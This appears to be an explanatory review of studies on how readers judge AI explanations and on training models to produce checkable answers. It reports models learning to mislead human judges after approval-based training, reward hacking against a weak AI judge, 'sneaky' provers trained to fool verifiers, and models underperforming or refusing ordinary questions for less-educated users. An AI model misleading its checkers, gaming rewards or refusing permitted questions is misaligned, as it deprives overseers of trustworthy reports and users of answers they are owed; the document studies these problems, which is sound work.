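Easy explanations and long ones both raise confidence, even though long text is more work to read. People who can't judge whether an argument is sound have to rely on features they can judge. If a text is easy, they may conclude that the topic is simple, or mistake smooth reading for familiarity. If it is long, they may assume that there are many reasons behind it. A scientific style worked in a similar way for Jonas and colleagues' readers. Some interfaces for checking AI output also make people more confident in wrong answers.

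Ease and length are poor guides to accuracy because a wrong answer can be as easy to read or as long as a right one. The AI-simplified scan reports that Proff and colleagues tested were both easy to read and long, which may partly explain why patients feel so sure of such summaries.

Wording helps readers more when it varies with how likely the text is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the AI's wording matched its internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and their AUC scores were higher than with ordinary explanations, although their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. The effect still needs a direct test, because the researchers simulated matched wording by selecting cases afterwards. A person simplifying a leaflet could try this by keeping "the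 only trial was small" next to the claim it applies to and leaving well-tested claims without a caveat.

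## Adding material that helps a weak reader check

A caveat such as "the only trial was small" gives readers a reason to doubt a claim but no way to find out whether it is right. A writer can also help them check the claim by linking to the original sentence or including an argument against the conclusion. Whether readers use this material depends largely on how much work the check takes.

### When checking is worth the effort

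Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant, "If your rent is two weeks late, you lose your deposit," but under the lease any late payment could cost the deposit. If such answers are wrong one time in ten and a wrong one costs $300, believing the chatbot costs $30 on average. If reading the whole lease would take an evening that the tenant values at $50, it makes sense to believe the chatbot. But if the answer links to the clause, checking takes only a minute and is worth doing.

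Even a quick check is useful only if it might reveal the mistake. A tenant with a 50% chance of noticing the words "any sum" saves $15 on average by opening the link, while a tenant who would never notice them saves nothing.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test how effort affects people's reliance on AI. People had to pick the true exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw a highlighted path to it, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, both groups accepted wrong suggestions about equally often. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions, presumably because following a line is much less work than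 solving the maze. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was easier to check or when right answers paid more.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies, including the mazes. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. Most of the unhelpful explanations showed which words or numbers had influenced the AI, which is little help in judging whether its answer is right. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which may have made the pattern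 look clearer than it is.

Mazes are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall. A false step in a medical argument is harder for a patient to spot. And a failed check doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. Another path might still lead to the suggested exit, just as another clause might support what the chatbot said.

### Arguments for and against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested readers who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. High school graduates judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

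The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the model DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering. The third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation by a model told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

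| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced score | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 46% | 53.1% | Not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 60.5% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 49% | 57.5% | 64% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 42% | 58.0% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60.4% | 72% |

The third column is the share of wrong answers that people rejected, calculated as 100% minus the share the paper reports they accepted. People rejected the most wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides and the fewest when they saw the one-sided explanation, even though they rated that explanation most helpful.

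Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided format improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because the reasoning trace had the same balanced score. On d′, which measures that ability separately from a general willingness to accept answers, the trace scores 0.57 and the two-sided arguments 0.54, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. Readers of the trace were just more willing than readers of the two-sided arguments to accept any answer. The two-sided format is still the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

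The study is also too small to show that two-sided arguments help people catch errors. Its percentages fit 24 people, not 25, in both the two-sided and the answer-only groups. The two-sided group rejected 51 of its 96 wrong answers and the answer-only group rejected 44 of its 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). A trial would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, even if each person's judgments were independent of one another.

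The gap between the two-sided and one-sided explanations is larger, at 11 percentage points (p = 0.017). But it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons the researchers made, and a simpler analysis in their appendix is consistent with no difference.

The claim in the title has even less support. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was 44% with the one-sided explanation and 47% with no explanation, so by their own measure explanations did not increase false trust.

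A better trial would probably need more specific objections too. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone might have mishandled a substitution or forgotten to halve the result. Those mistakes are possible in any such calculation, and the solution contained neither. An objection of this kind gives the reader nothing to look for, just like "exceptions may apply". An objection such as "The clause says 'any sum', so a late water bill may count too" would give the tenant specific words to check in the lease.

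### Why the same aid can help in one task and not in another

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI explanations helped with logic questions but not with visual puzzles, in which people had to work out which shape completed a pattern. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which made them surer but no more accurate.

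The logic questions came from the US law school admission test. For these, 80 people each saw one of four displays, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
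| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with the AI explanation did better than the AI alone, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The paper reports the same test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's errors. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the recovery figures need confirmation.

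The two tasks may have given different results because their explanations took different amounts of effort to check. A logic question includes all its premises, so a reader can check the explanation against the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle has to describe shapes in words, and following it may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. The experiments didn't test this, and they also used different models, with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions.

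If that account is right, an explanation should help a tenant who has the lease open more than it helps a patient who can't read the scan.

### Layout and length

A writer can also make checking easier without adding reasoning. In the experiment with maths solutions by Zhou and colleagues, the interactive diagram was one of three layouts that kept the problem next to the solution and gave each quantity its own colour. Of the other two, one showed the solution as highlighted text, one step at a time, and the other showed it as lines resembling computer code. Accuracy was 80.6% with the highlighted text and 82.5% with the code, both between the scores for ordinary text and the diagram.

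Those scores are less impressive than they look, because each person saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Finding the exact faulty step is better evidence, because nobody can do that by rejecting everything. People found it in 66% of cases with ordinary text, 79% with highlighted text, 80% with the code and 85% with the diagram. However, the participants were undergraduates checking grade-school maths, so they could have solved the problems themselves. The time the diagram saved could be due to chance.

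There is much less evidence on length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of them wrong. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into short, medium and long. The estimated chance of rejecting a wrong answer was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones.

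This doesn't establish that medium length is best. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three in each of the three length groups, so one obvious mistake among the medium ones could account for much of the difference. Length also varied along with the question, because the same answer wasn't written at three lengths. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 13% to 42% for short answers and from 36% to 71% for medium ones.

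Friedman and colleagues also tested only one kind of error. They left the reasoning intact and changed the conclusion, so a reader could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't match the reasoning.

### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as visiting a series of websites, and the record of those steps can be too long for most people to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to find a better way to present such records through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

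In one task in the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the people affected noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

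The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. People correctly judged 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist. The checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain why people did best with the checklist. People who accepted wrong results often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

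For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the results were wrong. The paper reports accuracy as percentages (72.9% and 77.1%), and the counts below follow from its published averages.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
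|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong results accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The new display did not help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting two more right results. With the ordinary record, people were less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the right ones, so they could have used their doubts to decide what to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. The averages for wrong results come from only 11 acceptances per display, and the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero.

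One likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, which appeared even when the agent was wrong. A tick repeats the agent's claim in a form that people believe more quickly. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. For the aquarium task, a more useful display would put "Youth price not found; this total uses an estimate" next to the total. However, participants could use a web browser and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the display.

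Other researchers have tried marking suspicious steps automatically. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a display that flags possible errors in an AI model's reasoning after checking facts online and testing the logic with software. The sixteen users they interviewed found it helpful, but interviews can't measure how many errors people would catch or how many sound steps they would reject. Rejecting sound steps is a particular concern because the system deliberately flags a claim as a factual error whenever sources conflict or are missing.

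### Evidence that readers can open

The display for agents included links to evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence and explanations when both are available. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and was wrong half the time. People could use the verdict or choose "do more research", and everyone could open two evidence documents on the same page.

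| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation, but the explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often they used wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from misleading people. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because everyone had access. "Do more research" is also an easier choice than declaring the AI wrong, and people chose it for about a quarter of the right verdicts.

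The study does show that people will open evidence when it is close at hand. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links in earlier studies that linked to outside websites. The tasks differed in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that a little extra effort deters people from checking.

A weaker reader can open every link and still judge the evidence by its appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable.

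### Choosing what to add

The woman whose follow-up scan showed a spot on her liver could get this table with her simplified report:

| Simplified version | Radiologist's report |
|---|---|
| The scan did not show any spread of your cancer | "Metastasis cannot be excluded" |
| Your doctor may suggest another scan | "Recommend liver MRI within six weeks" |
| Spots like this are common and usually harmless | No matching passage |
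| Left out | "Unchanged" |
| Left out | "Small gallstone" |

The first three rows link each simple statement to its source, so she can see where the two differ. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes such links between AI summaries of patients' medical records and the passages behind them. Participants answered questions that required understanding both texts, so the study tested comprehension, not error detection. In the agent study, a display full of links did not change how many errors people accepted.

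Links can be wrong as well. Software generates the links in *Traceable Text*, and they don't necessarily show where the AI got a statement. A link to a passage that only resembles the claim could make an error look well supported. Printing the original words next to the simple ones, as in the table, is therefore safer than showing a small link that most patients will never open.

The last two rows mark what the simplified version leaves out, which its links can't show. No experiment described here tested marking omissions on its own. The closest is the agents' checklist, which one participant liked because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find". A long list of trivial omissions could make an important one easy to miss, so the writer should list first any that would change the reader's decision.

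Showing the reader the strongest objection has been tested directly, but the result is promising at best. For this patient, the objection might read, "The radiologist could not rule out that this spot is cancer, which is why the report asks for an MRI." Unlike the vague objections in the maths study, this one corrects the most dangerous misunderstanding and points to a sentence she can find in the report. It should appear next to the reassuring statement, since she may stop reading once she feels reassured. But a writer who has noticed this problem should also correct the simplified sentence, and a hospital would still need an expert to review the report.

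Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain in their own words what they have been told, a practice known as teach-back. None of the experiments in this section included it, so they can't show whether it helps people catch errors. Teach-back can reveal an error introduced by simplification only if the listener has read the original explanation.

Explaining something back also takes effort, which may make readers more careful without making them better judges. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forcing people to think before relying on an AI led them to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Asking the patient "Which sentence in the report says that?" might be more useful, because the patient would have to look for the sentence and would find "Metastasis cannot be excluded" instead.

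## Training AI systems to write for a weaker checker

Links, objections and checklists are added after an AI system has produced its answer, but developers can also train the system to write answers that are easier to check. The difficulty is choosing what to reward. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train the model to explain them clearly, and rewarding every answer a checker accepts can train it to mislead the checker.

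### Right answers that people can't follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got much better at maths, but its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

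In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

*Legibility* is how easily a reader or weaker model can follow and check a piece of reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by how accurately people judged solutions in a limited time. A legible solution has to let a reader tell whether the answer is right, but it doesn't have to describe how the model found that answer.

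### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game*. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

The game aims at two properties:

- *Completeness*: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of those solutions.
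- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any model of the prover's kind could write.

A verifier has perfect completeness if it accepts every right solution and perfect soundness if it rejects every wrong one. A verifier that accepts 95 of 100 right solutions and 10 of 100 wrong ones has neither. Soundness is harder to achieve than a good score on a test with planted errors, because the verifier must reject typical mistakes and also the most misleading wrong solution a model could find.

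Both ideas come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the checker carries out every check exactly. Language models and people don't, so Kirchner and colleagues tried only to approximate the two properties.

Each round of the game has four steps:

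1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score the right solutions above the wrong ones, using problems whose answers the researchers know.
3. The prover practises two roles on a separate set of problems. In the helpful role it tries to write right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to write wrong ones that the verifier scores highly.
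4. The researchers add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training material. Then both models start again from their original state, and the verifier learns from the larger collection.

The sneaky role is meant to improve the verifier. A verifier trained only on accidental mistakes would miss some errors, and a prover trained to produce solutions it accepts would gradually make more of them. In the game, a wrong solution that the verifier accepts in one round becomes a training example in the next.

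The reward that worked best compared each solution's score with the average for the same problem:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, above-average score | Reward | Penalty |
| Wrong, above-average score | Penalty | Reward |
| Right or wrong, below-average score | Fixed penalty | Fixed penalty |

Another version of the reward put more weight on whether the solution fitted the role and less on whether it was convincing. It worked worse, probably because the two roles developed different styles, which a verifier can learn to recognise instead of checking the maths. With the better reward, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but was close to guessing by the last.

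Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game, in which the prover could write anything, settles into a state with both completeness and soundness, but this guarantee does not extend to real models. In the experiments, the verifier did become harder to fool, since new provers trained only to deceive it needed more and more training to succeed. But the researchers tried only three kinds of attack and say that these were far from exhaustive.

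### What the human tests showed

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments of solutions from different stages of training, again with 45 seconds for each. Everyone saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly.

By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those the model had written before the game, and the model was solving many more problems. The game therefore maintained the solutions' legibility, but did not improve it, as accuracy rose.

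Kirchner and colleagues report people's overall accuracy, not separate results for correct and incorrect solutions. They also excluded problems for which the model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. The readers were weak mainly because they were short of time, since most adults can solve a grade-school problem in a few minutes. They differ in this from a patient who can't work out what her scan shows, because more time wouldn't help her.

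The evidence on deliberately wrong solutions is much thinner. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to check each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong ones, but the share fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

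The decline is plausible, though, because GPT-4 also judged more parts of the later wrong solutions to be sound. If the decline is real, the game produces a prover whose solutions are easier to check, but also a by-product that is better at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the misleading solutions to train AI critics.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of correct answers a *legibility tax*. OpenAI says the game kept about half of the gain in accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%.

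A tax of that size can use up much of the benefit of better checking. The acceptance rates below are invented:

| Out of 100 answers | Trained for correctness | Trained to be checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 56 (70%) | 54 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 (40%) | 6 (15%) |

Readers of the checkable answers are far better at judging correctness, but they accept only two fewer wrong answers because the model produces twice as many. They also accept slightly fewer right answers.

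Training for legibility may reduce accuracy less than the experiment suggests. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to decide when. Their prover also had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, whereas a person solving a hard problem usually makes a messy draft first and then writes a clean version.

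### Choosing a verifier of the right strength

The game worked similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train them. When the verifier was one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover often wrote repetitive filler and got the answer wrong. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become harder to fool.

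Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the tiny verifier was too weak to check the maths at all. The large one may have failed because it was so similar to the prover that the prover could predict its mistakes. They acknowledge that different training settings might have fixed both problems. The human judgments of solutions written for the large verifier come from the flawed pilot.

A developer who wants a model to write for patients would need a verifier that fails where patients fail, and nobody knows how large that verifier should be. The developer would also need a large set of questions with known answers. Those are easy to get for grade-school maths but not for whether a court would enforce a clause in a lease. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on one kind of problem will carry over to others, but they trained on a single set of maths problems and didn't test this.

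### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and a second could make its working readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only for correctness. Then they trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's answer. A translator in a second role wrote convincing wrong solutions to train the verifier, as in the original game.

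Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness, which originally required the prover to be right every time. They require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever the answer is right, because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable solutions to the others.

The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
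| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But copying the last line of a solution is easy, and a translator that changed nothing would have scored 57.0%. The result is useful only if the translated solutions are also easier to check, which Kim and Lee didn't test with people. They observe that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but so were many of the simplified texts that hid errors in earlier experiments.

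The joint method may also be better than its 22.3% score suggests. Kim and Lee note that another main cause of the low score could be that their version gave the model no room to reason before writing its solution. They used small, old models, which may also help explain why the gap is so much larger than in the original study.

### A faithful version of a wrong answer

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. On those problems, a translator that works as intended keeps the wrong answer and makes the reasoning behind it look clearer. The program that rewrote the radiologist's report with the kidneys swapped was also given a text that already contained an error. In Kim and Lee's system, a translation is "faithful" as long as its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator could even replace a step that looks wrong with one that looks right.

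In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing solution even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in that case both translators are trying to trick the verifier. Their proof avoids the problem because it ends with a verifier that rejects every wrong answer. A real verifier misses some wrong answers, and readers would then get those errors in a persuasive form.

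For the actual training, Kim and Lee reversed part of the reward. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that keeps that answer and scores above average loses points, and the more convincing it is, the more it loses. The table applies their published rule to four translations of one solution, using invented scores.

| Verifier's score compared with the average | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
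|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | −2 | −2 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| +1.4 | +1.4 | −1.4 |

The reversal discourages the most persuasive version of a wrong answer, but the flat penalty of 2 for below-average scores weakens this effect. The two least convincing translations get the lowest reward, although they would help a reader most. The highest reward goes to a translation that is slightly more convincing than average. Even the most convincing translation always gets a higher reward than the bottom two, because with four translations no score can be more than about 1.7 above the average on this scale, which is less than the penalty of 2.

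The faithful translator also isn't told when the solver is wrong, because only the sneaky one receives the true answer. It can become less convincing about wrong answers only by learning to recognise signs of error in the solver's text. A translator that wrote "this step doesn't follow" next to a doubtful step would help readers more, but this reward doesn't specifically encourage that.

### Passing half-finished reasoning to a weaker model

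Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, usually without training to make it legible. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use this reasoning. They define legibility as how thoroughly and precisely the text sets out what the stronger model did, and they measure it by giving weaker models unfinished reasoning.

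Suppose two models are asked how much 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost $2. One writes "12 pens make 4 groups of 3. Each group costs $2. So the total is 4 × 2 = $8." The other writes "Scale up: $8." A weaker model that sees only the first sentence of the longer version has a good chance of finishing the problem. The shorter version has no useful intermediate step before the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut each piece off at many points and had two small models, with 3.8 billion and about 1 billion parameters, continue from each point. A strong model's *transfer* score is the small models' average accuracy across all the cut-off points, counting only reasoning that originally reached the right answer. The table shows six of the 12 models.

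| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer, out of 12 | Rank for shortness, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Longer reasoning usually transferred better (a correlation of 0.68). Concise models probably skip steps that they don't need but a weaker model does. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also stayed similar when they removed every stretch of reasoning that already contained the answer.

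The link between accuracy and poor transfer is less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues say that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer, and report a correlation of −0.39. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer. Across the 12 overall rankings in the paper, the correlation is about −0.17. High accuracy doesn't guarantee reasoning that a weaker model can use, but a dozen models are too few to show a trade-off between the two.

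Finishing someone's reasoning is also different from finding a mistake in it, so the researchers tested error detection by asking small models to judge complete reasoning, some with planted errors and some with the strong models' own mistakes. In maths, small models made fewer false alarms and tended to catch more errors when they checked a model with a high transfer score. On logic questions with planted errors, they again made fewer false alarms but caught no more errors.

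In science, the benefit disappeared after adjustment for length. A small model can redo a calculation it is shown, but it can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned. The study had no human readers, so its rankings may not hold for people, who, unlike software, tire of long text.

### Training for approval alone

A developer who has no known answers to train on might reward whatever a checker approves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known study of how this can go wrong. Besides the programming task, it had people judge answers to questions about long stories within three minutes. Each answer came with an argument. Two of the models learned from scoring systems that imitated human ratings, and the programming model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests like those its evaluators wrote.

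| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the story task, the trained models invented statistics, picked supportive quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the wrong programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

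This study is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. The scoring systems were given none of the story text during this training. The model usually could not determine the answer and the scoring systems could not check it, so training could reward little besides persuasion.

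In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, used a newer model and let it reason first. Both the model's reward and its accuracy rose. When they cut the text again, accuracy fell but the original pattern did not return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for that pattern. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human tests.

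The original team replied that cutting text is common in training, and that withholding the story imitates judges who have no time to read it. That reasonably describes many weaker readers, including a patient who sees only a summary. The experiment still shows what can happen when nobody compares an answer with its source, though not how often normal preference training has this effect.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a newer test with fewer of these problems, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths, using approval from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during training. The model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from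 wrong ones.

Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The critic, which was the same model in a second role, argued against each solution and earned reward when the judge rejected it. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks.

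The critic could mislead the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text, much as people trusted longer AI explanations. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but kept the critic from explaining some objections clearly. Using a critic suits fields without an answer key better than the prover-verifier game does, though Kenton and colleagues tested it only on maths and with an AI judge.

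*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar gap between approval and honesty outside maths. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating. In one test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Asking for a short answer or describing a weaker reader

Most people can't retrain a model, but asking it for a short answer or telling it they know little about the subject can affect whether its answer is right.

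*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that most models gave more misinformation when told to be concise. The answers were marked by AI judges, which tend to prefer long answers, so the researchers checked 50 judgments of concise answers and 50 of ordinary ones by hand. They found three errors in each group, so this small sample gives no sign that the judges were simply penalising short answers.

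One possible reason is that correcting a question takes extra words. Suppose a tenant asks, "In one line, how many days' notice does my landlord have to give?" A good answer may be that it depends on the lease, the reason for ending it and the local law. "30 days" fits the request better but leaves out those conditions.

Information about the reader can affect a model's accuracy even when the length of the answer doesn't change. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested models on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did worse on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On science questions the losses were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant.

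Claude Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In some refusals, it gave the reason that the topic seemed outside the user's experience, although it gave other users the right answer. The other two models showed no such increase.

These models had to choose from fixed options, so the loss can't come from leaving out detail to simplify an explanation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that during training, less expert raters may have rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs, but they didn't test this. They also warn that the biographies they used, mostly written by AI, were caricatures that may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves that way, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may collect similar information.

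All three models are now very old, and newer research measures something slightly different. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared answers to prompts written with different levels of fluency in English. The models made few grammatical errors regardless of the prompt, but people whose prompts were poorly organised or used a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. The study measured writing quality, so it doesn't show whether current models still give these users more wrong answers. But a badly organised answer would be harder to check, and these users may already find checking difficult.

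A reader who wants a plain answer could ask for the full answer first, without mentioning their education, and then ask for a simpler version. This separates solving from explaining, as Kim and Lee did. None of these studies tested this approach with ordinary users, but the reader could check the full answer for the conditions that "30 days" leaves out.
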